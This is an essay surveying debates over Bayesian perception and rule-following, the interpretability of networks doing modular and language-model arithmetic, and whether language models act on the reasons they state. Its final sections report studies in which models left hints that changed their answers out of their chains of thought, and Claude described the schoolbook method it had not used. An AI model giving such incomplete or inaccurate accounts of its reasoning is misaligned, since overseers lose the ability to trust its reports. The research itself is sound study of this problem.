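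A more serious difficulty is that very simple devices can satisfy the same equations. For example, a pointer might slide along a ruler between two springs, one pulling it towards the 10-centimetre mark and the other, a quarter as stiff, pulling it towards 12. The pointer comes to rest at 10.4. If we replace the stiffer spring with a weaker one, the pointer moves towards 12, just as Bayes' rule requires when sight becomes less reliable. Kiefer admits that one could interpret almost any set of connected quantities as a set of propositions. He answers that only transitions between representations can be inferences, so the springs infer nothing unless their positions represent something. This avoids the absurd result, but his argument then depends on a theory of representation that he only sketches.

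### Behaving as if

Critics who say that the brain merely behaves as if it made Bayesian inferences may mean that nothing in it corresponds to a prior or a posterior. On this view, the theory describes which estimates people reach from which evidence, but not how they reach them. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, call models of this kind black-box models and contrast them with mechanistic models, which are meant to describe what happens in the brain. In the terms used for addition, a black-box model implies only that perception fits Bayes' rule, whereas a mechanistic model may imply that something like the rule guides it. Colombo and Seriès (2012) recommended the more cautious black-box view for the time being. They thought this could change if Bayesian models reliably predicted neural mechanisms as well as behaviour.

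Ned Block defends the cautious view with an experiment on pea plants, which Rescorla describes. Researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. Decision theory likewise recommends that a gambler play safe when she is rich enough to do so, and take risks when she is poor and needs a lucky win. Pea plants have no nervous system and presumably don't represent probabilities, so evolution can produce behaviour that fits the theory without such representations. Block thinks it may have done the same with our perceptual systems.

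Rescorla replies that nobody has offered a detailed Bayesian model of the pea plant. Only one pattern in the plant's growth matches the theory, whereas Bayesian models of vision explain many effects. One of these models assumes that the visual system has a prior favouring slow movement. It predicts that faint objects will seem to move more slowly than vivid ones, because the prior matters more when the evidence is weak. It also accounts for other illusions of motion. Rescorla argues, much as Chomsky did about grammars, that such explanatory success is a reason to believe that the states a theory describes are real.

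But the cautious view also allows for good predictions. A table listing the best estimate for every combination of inputs would give the same answers as a Bayesian calculation, and so would a system that had learned them by trial and error. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know how perception changes. In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch objects whose shapes showed that the light was coming from an unusual direction. Afterwards people saw shaded shapes differently, and their judgments of how light or dark a surface was also shifted. If one state in the visual system stores the assumption about light, changing that state should affect every judgment that depends on it. If shape and lightness have separate tables, there is no reason for both to change together. Davies's test of revision for tacit knowledge relied on the same kind of contrast.

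Block answers that whatever mechanism imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. That is possible, but as Rescorla says, someone would have to describe the mechanism and show that it predicts the changes equally well. Learning from rewards is not a promising candidate when people receive little or no feedback.

Evidence from the brain could help to decide the matter, even if it doesn't show the brain doing explicit arithmetic. Ernst and Banks suggested how neurons might combine sight and touch without calculating variances or weights. One group of neurons would respond to seen height and another to felt height, with each neuron responding most strongly to a certain height. A noisy image would activate a wider range of the visual neurons than a clear one, so the width of the activity would represent the variance. If the brain multiplied the two groups' activity height by height,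 the result would peak closer to the narrower pattern. If this is how the brain works, widening the visual activity without moving its peak should make people rely more on touch. Rescorla counts this sort of implicit coding as enough for literal Bayesian inference, although he says that no particular theory of how neurons encode probabilities is yet well confirmed.

Results like these could show that something like Bayes' rule guides perception, but not, by themselves, that the process is an inference. We can also take apart the springs, find out how the pointer reaches 10.4, and still doubt that it has inferred anything. In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi denies that Bayesian models support an inferential view of perception. According to Ludwig and Munroe, Orlandi regards the supposed priors as biases that the environment has built into the visual system. On this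 view, the biases make the system respond lawfully without representing any assumption about light or speed.

### Who draws the inference?

Ludwig and Munroe argue that such processes cannot be inferences, whatever the experiments show. An inference, they say, needs someone to draw it, who must take the premises to support the conclusion. It also relates beliefs or similar attitudes, which always belong to somebody, and not just any states with content. A series of wishes is not an inference even if the things wished for form a valid argument. They also argue that whoever reasons about visual angles needs the concept of an angle. Small children and animals see sizes correctly without this concept, so the perceiver does not draw the inference, and if anyone does, it must be a second thinker inside her.

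Ludwig and Munroe then argue that no part of the visual system could be this thinker. A belief's function is to guide action in light of what someone wants. Tree rings lack this function, so although they vary with the tree's age, they do not represent it to the tree. A perceptual module, a part of the brain that performs one perceptual task largely on its own, has a function, as a heart does, but no desires. It also lacks a general command of concepts. Ludwig and Munroe say the theory treats the module like a vision scientist, but a scientist can also use the concept of distance to plan a journey or hang a picture, while the module uses its supposed concept of distance for only one task.

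Bayesian theories have their own difficulty with goals. Bayes' rule assigns probabilities to a range of heights, but we see only one. Many models select that height by weighing how bad each possible mistake would be. Ludwig and Munroe object that the mistakes are bad for the perceiver, not for her visual system. They also compare the selection to Pascal's wager, since someone who decides that believing in God is in her interest has not inferred that God exists.

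Ludwig and Munroe add that even if a module could think, this would not explain how thinking is possible. We can explain how a research team solved a problem by describing what each member worked out, but this assumes that the members can think. If we explain the module's thinking by positing smaller thinkers, we face the same question about them, and so on without end. If we can explain what the module does without further thinkers, we could have explained perception that way from the start, without positing inferences in the module. Dennett's answer was to make the inner agents simpler at each stage. Ludwig and Munroe reply that even a simple agent needs goals and concepts to infer at all, and that the contents theorists ascribe to these agents do not get simpler from one stage to the next.

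The demand for general concepts is the most debatable part of this argument. Stich allowed inferences between states that lead only to a narrow range of conclusions, but Ludwig and Munroe's standard would rule these out by definition. The choice between regress and dispensability is also less stark than it sounds, because an engineer can explain a chip's column-adders by describing their switches, and it is still useful to know that the chip contains them. Ludwig and Munroe could accept this, since calling parts of the chip column-adders describes how it is organised without implying that anything in it thinks. They propose to treat perception in the same way.

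### The structure of reasoning without its content

They borrow the psychologist Egon Brunswik's term "ratiomorphic" for a process whose causal structure matches that of a piece of reasoning and which generally produces useful perceptions. The steps of such a process need not be about anything. Similarly, we assign numbers to masses and use arithmetic to keep track of how the masses are related, though the masses themselves contain no numbers.

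The pointer between the springs matches the structure of the Bayesian calculation. If its position determined how tall a block looked to someone, the process would be ratiomorphic. Describing a process as inference can therefore help researchers guess how a mechanism works and predict illusions, but on Ludwig and Munroe's view such predictions depend only on the structure of the process.

Ludwig and Munroe also reject an intermediate position, on which the brain does not reason but does contain representations that work like maps. Distances between points on a map correspond to distances in a city, and relations between brain states might likewise correspond to relations in the environment. They answer that correspondence is not representation. The cars in one row of a car park may correspond to those in the next, but neither row represents the other. Correspondence also runs in both directions,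 but a city does not represent its map. They conclude that a map represents a city only because someone uses it, for example to find a restaurant. The perceiver does not use the supposed maps in her visual system, and Ludwig and Munroe have already argued that there is nobody else inside her to use them.

### Three replies

The most direct reply is that scientists may give old words new meanings. Ludwig and Munroe accept this on the same condition as Bennett and Hacker, but they think "inference" and "representation", once redefined, explain nothing we could not explain without them. Rescorla believes representation does explain something. A prior in favour of slow speeds produces good estimates where most things move slowly and bad ones where they do not, and he says we cannot explain this without mentioning that the prior is about speed. Ludwig and Munroe could answer that only the resulting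 experience is accurate or inaccurate, and that its causes merely have a structure that suits some environments better than others. Both sides would then predict the same errors but disagree about whether the intermediate states are themselves accurate or inaccurate.

Another reply is that structure and causal role together are enough for representation. Kiefer points out that a model in the brain can operate when the thing it models is absent, as in dreams and mental images, which the rows of cars cannot do. The causal role may also explain why representation runs in only one direction. Suppose a delivery robot steers by a stored map that nobody looks at. The map guides the robot through the city, but nothing uses the city to move through the map. If a street on the map is in the wrong place, the robot hits a wall. Ludwig and Munroe object that "using" a structure then means only that the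 structure causes appropriate behavior. Kiefer's side can accept that description and ask what else using a map could be, even for a person. A person can also consider whether her map is accurate, but she need not do so every time she follows it. However, the standard of accuracy for the robot's map comes partly from the people who built the robot, so a defender of maps in the brain still needs something like Millikan's evolutionary history to say what would count as an error there.

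Rupert questions the division between persons and their parts that shapes the debate. He objects to philosophers who set aside a scientific finding as subpersonal because their question concerns persons. Psychologists do not separate the two in this way, and he gives the example of a 2005 study by Marco Perugini of attitudes to smoking and snacks. Perugini measured the attitudes people stated in questionnaires and the implicit attitudes revealed by an association test. With snacks, stated attitudes predicted deliberate behaviour and implicit attitudes predicted spontaneous behaviour. With smoking, the two interacted, so that the effect of an implicit attitude depended on the stated one. Perugini treats both kinds of attitude as causes of behaviour and does not assign them to different levels. Rupert concludes that there is no personal level. He argues that we cannot establish one just by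 telling personal states from subpersonal ones fairly reliably, because people once picked out supposed witches fairly reliably by their warts and ragged clothes, though the distinction explained nothing.

If Rupert is right, there is only one system with many interacting states, so we need not choose between the perceiver and a second thinker inside her. Ludwig and Munroe could still ask whether a state that tracks visual angle interacts with the others as a belief does, since Rupert's view does not settle this. He accepts that mental states differ in important ways, as solids differ from gases without belonging to a different level of nature. He also does not take the success of Bayesian models to show that the brain reasons as they describe. He regards the assumption that people make the best possible use of their evidence as an efficient way to search for good models, and he expects the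 models that finally fit the data to also include noise and imperfect shortcuts.

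## Whether trained networks contain rules or only fit them, 1986 to 2026

It is hard to find out whether the visual system contains a prior, partly because nobody can change only one signal in a living person's brain. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight, alter a single number and run the same input again. But good methods for interpreting what they find are recent. When psychologists and linguists first argued about rules in networks, they mostly compared the networks' answers with children's.

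### Past tenses without a stated rule

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that converted the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. It had more than 200,000 adjustable connections, one between each of its 460 input units and each of its 460 output units. They trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. At first the network gave "came" as the past tense of "come". Soon after they added the new verbs, it began to produce forms like "comed", and with further training it went back to "came". Many children go through similar stages, and errors such as "comed" and "sleeped" had seemed good evidence that a child has discovered the rule "add -ed".

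Nobody had given the network the rule of adding "-ed", and no part of it dealt only with regular verbs. Connections that helped turn "walk" into "walked" also helped turn "come" into "came". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule can describe what speakers do without being stored anywhere inside them. Children might therefore produce past tenses that fit the rule without using it.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long reply in 1988. They pointed out that the network gave the wrong past tense for about a third of the unfamiliar regular verbs in its test, and that it turned "mail" into "membled". They argued that "comed" appeared only because the training had switched abruptly from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs, which does not happen to children. Because the network's input contained only sounds, it could not give "ring" different past tenses in "she rang the bell"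 and "police ringed the building". It could also have learned to reverse the sounds of every verb, a pattern found in no human language. Pinker later defended the view that speakers have a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones.

Most of these objections concern what the network could and could not do, so a better network might answer them. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell argued in 2018 that a newer design answered most of them. Even if they are right, we still would not know whether the better network contained the rule. A blog post, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, notes that people once argued that language depends on rules, that networks are bad at learning rules, and that networks would therefore be bad at language. Language models now write fluent English, so at least one premise is wrong, but their fluency does not show which. The post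 suggests that evidence about how a model reaches its answers would be more informative than test scores.

### Adding on a circle

Quine asked what could show that a speaker is guided by one of two equivalent grammars rather than the other. Davies answered that a single inner state should explain all the cases a rule covers. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies the same test to networks. If researchers alter a common cause, all the answers that depend on it should change, whereas altering one memorised answer should change only that answer.

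Researchers have carried out this kind of test most thoroughly on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and worked out how it answered the rest.

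The method they described is easiest to follow on a circle of 113 evenly spaced numbers, about 3.19 degrees apart. To add 100 and 50, the method adds their angles, 318.6 and 159.3 degrees. The sum is 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The method needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. It can get the cosine of the combined angle from these with an identity that students learn in trigonometry:

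cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 100 and 50, this gives 0.750 × (−0.935) − (−0.662) × 0.354 ≈ −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The score for each possible answer is then the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. The score is 1 for 37, where the difference is zero, and lower for every other number.

But on this circle, 38 would score 0.998, almost as high as the score for 37. The network avoided near-ties by using five other circles, on which the gap between neighbouring numbers is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The right answer, 37, gets the highest score on all five. If the circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 38 scores about −2.

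Regular wave patterns in the weights first suggested this reading, and interventions supported it. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' contribution to the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the network's error, measured by the average of −log *p*, fell by 70%. Accuracy did not change when they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer with formulas that each used the sines and cosines of a single circle.

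At first the network memorised the training sums, which took about 1,400 passes through them, and it did badly on sums it had not seen. Over the next 8,000 passes it still got the training sums right and the new ones wrong. But during this period, removing the circles did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums, so the network was coming to rely on the circles for those answers. The memorised answers faded only afterwards, because the training penalised large weights and the circles could produce the right answers with smaller ones. The network then suddenly improved on new sums, an effect researchers call grokking.

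Someone who saw only the network's answers to the training sums would have noticed no change between the early and late stages. We knew which grammar guided Quine's Danish schoolboys only because we knew what their teachers had taught them, but here researchers could find out by examining the network itself.

Failing to find a rule in a network is weaker evidence than finding one. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and for some time their method seemed much less orderly than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had been looking for the wrong circles, and arranging the numbers by their exponents as powers of a single number showed that the network multiplies by adding angles. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2, the second power, by 6, the third, we can add the exponents and look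 up the fifth power, which is 5. This is also the remainder when we divide 12 by 7.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that different networks can learn different methods of computing the same function. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the method of adding angles the Clock. Some of their networks seemed to use another method, the Pizza, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle.

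A clock face shows why midpoints are useful. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies on the line that joins 3 and 9, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Every pair of hours that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on this line. Pairs that add up to 7 have theirs on a slightly rotated line, which runs from halfway between 3 and 4 to halfway between 9 and 10. The lines divide the face into slices like those of a pizza, and the slice containing a midpoint gives the sum.

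The midpoint method fails at the centre, where all the lines cross. The hours 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The confidence of a network's answers should therefore be lower for those pairs if it uses midpoints, but equal for all pairs if it adds angles.

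Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant. Attention controls how much each part of the input counts. In the constant-attention version, confidence depended on the distance between the two numbers, and the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network got only a third of the sums right with a single circle but 91% with three, because each circle worked well for some pairs that the others worked badly for. The standard transformer's confidence did not depend on distance in this way, and it got every sum right with only three circles. Both complete networks were perfectly accurate, so testing their answers could not have told them apart.

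Zhong and colleagues seemed to have found trained networks that compute the same function by two different procedures, but later work disputed the difference. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped neurons by circle and studied each group as a whole. The supposed Clock network contained the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in both. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

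The correction affects how we should interpret the earlier experiments. Removing the circles shows that the network relies on them, but it would rely on them whether it added angles or took midpoints. An intervention can show which of two procedures guides a network only if its effects would differ between the two. Nanda and colleagues established that their network did not look up its answers in a list, but they had weaker evidence about how it combined the angles.

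Whether two networks use the same procedure also depends on how finely we describe it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a general description based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. According to McCracken and colleagues, each circle similarly favours a group of candidates that includes the right answer, and the groups overlap at that answer. The Clock and the Pizza would then be two ways of carrying out one algorithm. Someone who asks which grammar guides a speaker also has to choose how finely to describe it, since two grammars may differ in ways that matter for one purpose but not for another.

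*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also uses trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer had to add numbers given either directly or through variables, as in "*a* is 5". It appears to handle both kinds of problem with a single circuit (a group of connected components that together perform a task), which is the sort of common cause that Davies required.

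### How language models do arithmetic

Small networks trained only on arithmetic may be a poor guide to language models, which encounter arithmetic among all the other things people write. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with no special training in arithmetic. To find which neurons affected the answers, they replaced a neuron's activity during one problem with its activity during another and recorded how the answer changed. In their main model, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the correct answers.

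Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more probable as the answer. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the probability of 158, but also of 157 and 159. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The neurons' combined effects usually picked out the right answer, though no single neuron could. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and classified 91% of the important neurons as one or more types of heuristic neuron.

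They then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other sums. Each answer depends on several types, and some neurons fail to respond to sums they should cover, which is why accuracy did not fall further. When the model made mistakes, it was usually because the relevant neurons pushed too weakly towards the right answer, not because there were too few of them.

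This is good evidence that the schoolbook method doesn't guide these models when they answer immediately. Other rules may still guide them, since "if the result is between 150 and 180, favour those numbers" is also a rule. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for categories that people find natural. They add that their models process a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and that a model that processes digits separately might work differently.

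*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues for a more orderly process, in which three language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by the Clock method. A number's position along the helix records its size, and its position around the coil records its remainders. The two findings may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to a range of results could be detecting a position along the helix, and one that responds to even numbers could be detecting a position around it. But the main evidence for the Clock method was that the models form a helix for the answer. They might form it in some other way, and the work on small networks is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

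A result from 2026 suggests that at least one language model has a general procedure for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports work by Feucht and colleagues on how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions that require addition, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model uses the same decimal mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, rather than a circle of twelve for months, seven for weekdays and twenty-four for hours. August is the eighth month, so the mechanism presumably arrives at 14, which another part of the model has to convert to February.

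*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* also warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit, because several computations run in parallel and none determines the answer alone. For 36 + 59, the circle of 10 can establish only that the answer ends in 5, and the circle of 2 only that it is odd. Damage to one circle should therefore have different effects from damage to the carry connection in a decimal calculator, even though both systems use the number ten.

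### Claude's account of its own method

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives more detail about the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer and the other found its last digit. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only had to narrow the answer to about ten numbers. A list of memorised sums would not explain why the component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active outside explicit sums, such as when the model had to supply the year in which a journal's thirty-sixth volume came out.

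When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it nevertheless described the schoolbook method. They suggested that it had learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of producing answers. Nothing in its training would have forced its explanations to match its method. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a news summary of the research, notes that the methods used to find the parallel paths capture only part of what happens inside the model, so they could have missed some trace of carrying.

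Claude's description was wrong about the cause of its answer, but a rule can be the standard for an answer without causing it. A woman who knows by heart that 8 + 7 is 15 may count on her fingers when a child asks her why. She got 15 from memory, but if a careful count disagreed, she would trust the count. Unlike Claude, though, she would not normally claim to have got her original answer by the method she demonstrates. Claude might also treat the schoolbook method as a standard, but so far we have seen only that it can recite the method.

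### Tacit knowledge and internal signs of understanding

Language models may also have common causes for what they say about the world. Budding argues that some of them have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Davies had argued in 1990 that networks of the usual kind could not have it. He thought inputs with something in common, such as "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", would need to share an internal property that triggered the common cause. In a network, "coffee" produces a slightly different pattern of activity in each phrase, so there may be no such property. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar enough to lead to the same processing. Language models convert words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists.

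Her main evidence is a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted the model's activity until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored one part at a time to see which brought the answer back. They then changed the weights in that part so that the model would place the tower in another city. The model usually gave the new location even when the sentence was reworded, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. According to Budding, after an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model stated that people pass the Brandenburg Gate when they walk to it.

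These results resemble what Davies's test of revision requires of a speaker who learns that "John" names someone else. They also go a little beyond Evans's rat, whose aversion only kept it from eating one food, because the edited model used the tower's new location to give directions. But the edits did not always carry over to reworded sentences, and they sometimes affected unrelated ones. Budding also mentions a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the researchers found where the model had stored the fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns an early model.

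Her argument depends less on the word "knowledge" than on the causal claim. She sets aside the objection that tacit knowledge involves no belief or justification, and asks only whether common causes guide what a model writes. Her conclusion is plausible in that sense, but it would be harder to defend if "know" meant the way a tourist knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) more boldly propose three levels at which a model might have something like the kind of understanding that Wittgenstein said consists in "seeing connections". At the lowest level, the model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the next, it connects different things, such as Michael Jordan and basketball. At the highest, it replaces separate facts with a principle that unifies them, as the addition network did with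 its memorised sums.

For the lowest level they cite a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, to its name and to the description "the coloured bridge in SF". The pattern was strongest for this particular bridge, which suggests that it was more than a response to famous landmarks. It also affected what the model said. When Anthropic's researchers amplified it, the model turned almost any conversation to the bridge, even naming it when asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories.

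Baker and Hacker would have objected that Wittgenstein was describing what people do when they understand, and that a pattern of activity does not see connections. Beckmann and Queloz partly avoid this objection because they claim only that such patterns function analogously to human concepts. They also stress that models often run several mechanisms for one task in parallel, which makes their understanding, if they have any, very unlike ours. The causal tests give the analogy some support because they show that the pattern affects what the model writes about the bridge, but a model could pass them without ever recognising a mistake in what it had written about the bridge.

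### Which answers are mistakes

Kripke's sceptic has a weaker case with the network that adds modulo 113 than with a person. Researchers can test all 12,769 possible sums, so no rival function can differ from addition on sums too long to test. Testing every sum still doesn't settle what counts as a mistake.

Suppose the researchers had mistakenly listed 40 as the answer to 100 + 50 among the training sums. The network would output 40 while it relied on memorised answers, and probably 37 once it relied on circles. Interventions could reveal which procedure had produced the answer, but not which answer was wrong. We would call 37 correct because we wanted the network to add, but someone who wanted it to reproduce the list would call 37 a mistake. Millikan might look to the network's history to decide which is correct, but that history supports both answers. The training rewarded agreement with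 the list, including the 40, yet the circles survived because they gave the right sums for the other pairs.

The network for modular addition cannot compare its answers with the correct ones. The training program does that from outside, and nothing does it after training ends. Some of what happens in these networks looks like correction, since one circle makes up for the weaknesses of another, and the training procedure removed the memorised answers once a better method was in place. This does not show that the networks hold themselves to a rule, because nobody thinks that of the memory that stores every digit three times, which also repairs its errors.

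Users can still correct a language model in words after its training. If Claude wrote 85 for 36 + 59, a user could tell it to check the carry, and it might then write 95. In that case the schoolbook rule, which did not guide its first answer, may have guided its second. To find out, researchers would have to alter the model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes.

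## Whether language models act on the rules and reasons they state, 2022 to 2026

When a language model gets a sum wrong, it can quote the rule for carrying, agree that it broke the rule and correct its answer. No part of a brain can do this, which is why, on the normativity argument, brains do not follow rules. To apply that argument to language models, its defenders need another reason to deny that a model is citing a rule or admitting a mistake. One reason may be that the rules and reasons a model states are unrelated to what it does, which researchers can test. Another may be that a model does not take part in the practices that make words count as citing a rule or admitting a mistake, but it is less clear how experiments could test that.

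### A rule book written for a model

Anthropic has tried to explain its rules to its model Claude, whereas the engineers who design a calculator know the rule for carrying but do not explain it to the calculator. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and its primary audience is Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does lay down. It wants Claude to understand its situation so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". Anthropic also gives reasons for prohibiting the few things Claude should never do, such as helping someone make biological weapons, because it wants Claude to understand the reasoning and ideally agree.

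Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document to train Claude, both by generating artificial training examples and by ranking Claude's responses. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, describes how a user, Richard Weiss, had already persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its values. The text was not in the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training.

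Neither reciting a rule nor behaving as it requires shows that the rule guides behaviour. A schoolboy can recite the rule against running in the corridor while breaking it. A model might give honest answers because they scored well in training, and the explanation of why honesty matters might have made no difference. One could test whether such explanations matter by training two copies of a model on the same examples, including the explanations for only one copy, and comparing the copies in situations that the examples did not cover. It is easier to test whether the reasons a model states for a particular answer influenced that answer.

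### Planting a hint

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives three conditions for these steps to explain the answer. The steps must make a causal difference, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must include every factor critical to the conclusion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds that the question should influence the answer only through the written reasoning. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. If Moore's juror explained his verdict by citing the evidence, his explanation would be unfaithful, because his horoscope had persuaded him.

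An experimenter can plant something like the horoscope on purpose. She asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably made the difference, and she checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training led models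 to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models with publicly available weights. One hint attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and another to a stolen answer key. In 10,276 of 35,856 trials, the model switched to the suggested answer. It acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged the stolen key 79.4% of the time but their supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

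These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgement. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Two methods applied to the same responses also gave different overall rates, 82.6% for the one that began by searching for keywords and 69.7% for the other. For the professor's opinion, they gave 97.3% and 53.9%, perhaps because a model can mention the professor without presenting his opinion as its reason. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. The experiments show that models often leave out something that influenced their answers, but do not give a reliable figure for how often.

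### Changing a step

A model that fails to mention a hint has given an incomplete account of how it reached its answer, but the steps it did write may still have contributed to it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning (for example, changing a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the written steps, the mistake should often carry through to it.

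Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, was more likely to carry an altered step through to a wrong answer when the task was harder. This happened in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Because Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the mathematics problems but statements in the others, they also altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task, where the mistake carried through 64.5% of the time. It seems the model could solve easy problems without its written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings, including work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer. A more capable model would presumably need written steps less often on the same tests.

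Suppose a woman is adding two long numbers, and someone secretly changes a digit in her working. If she still gets the right answer, she was not relying on what she had written. A wrong answer would show that she was relying on it but did not notice that it broke the rule. Someone who treats the rule for addition as her standard should be able to rely on her working and also notice when a line of it is wrong.

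Models sometimes seem to recognise a mistake in their working, for instance by writing that the problem gave the number as 3, not 7. Jia and Mu counted such corrections in 26.9% of cases, but they used a language model to sort the responses, and the results depended on how they worded its instructions. Among responses that reached the right answer, the share counted as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across different wordings. When two people sorted 500 responses by hand, they classed many of the supposed corrections as silently ignoring the mistake. There is therefore good evidence that models can recover from a mistake in their working, but much weaker evidence that they recognise it as a mistake.

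A stated reason also implies how a model should decide other cases. If a model says it rejected a loan application because the applicant earned too little, a higher income should change its decision. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes tests that alter the factors a model has called decisive. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside models and identified concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing. They then removed these concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect varied greatly from layer to layer, and the presence of shared concepts did not reliably indicate that they produced the answer.

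### Proofs that a computer has checked

An argument can be good even if it does not describe how its author reached the conclusion. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The checking program, Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before by fixed logical rules, so a proof that passes is correct no matter what wrote it.

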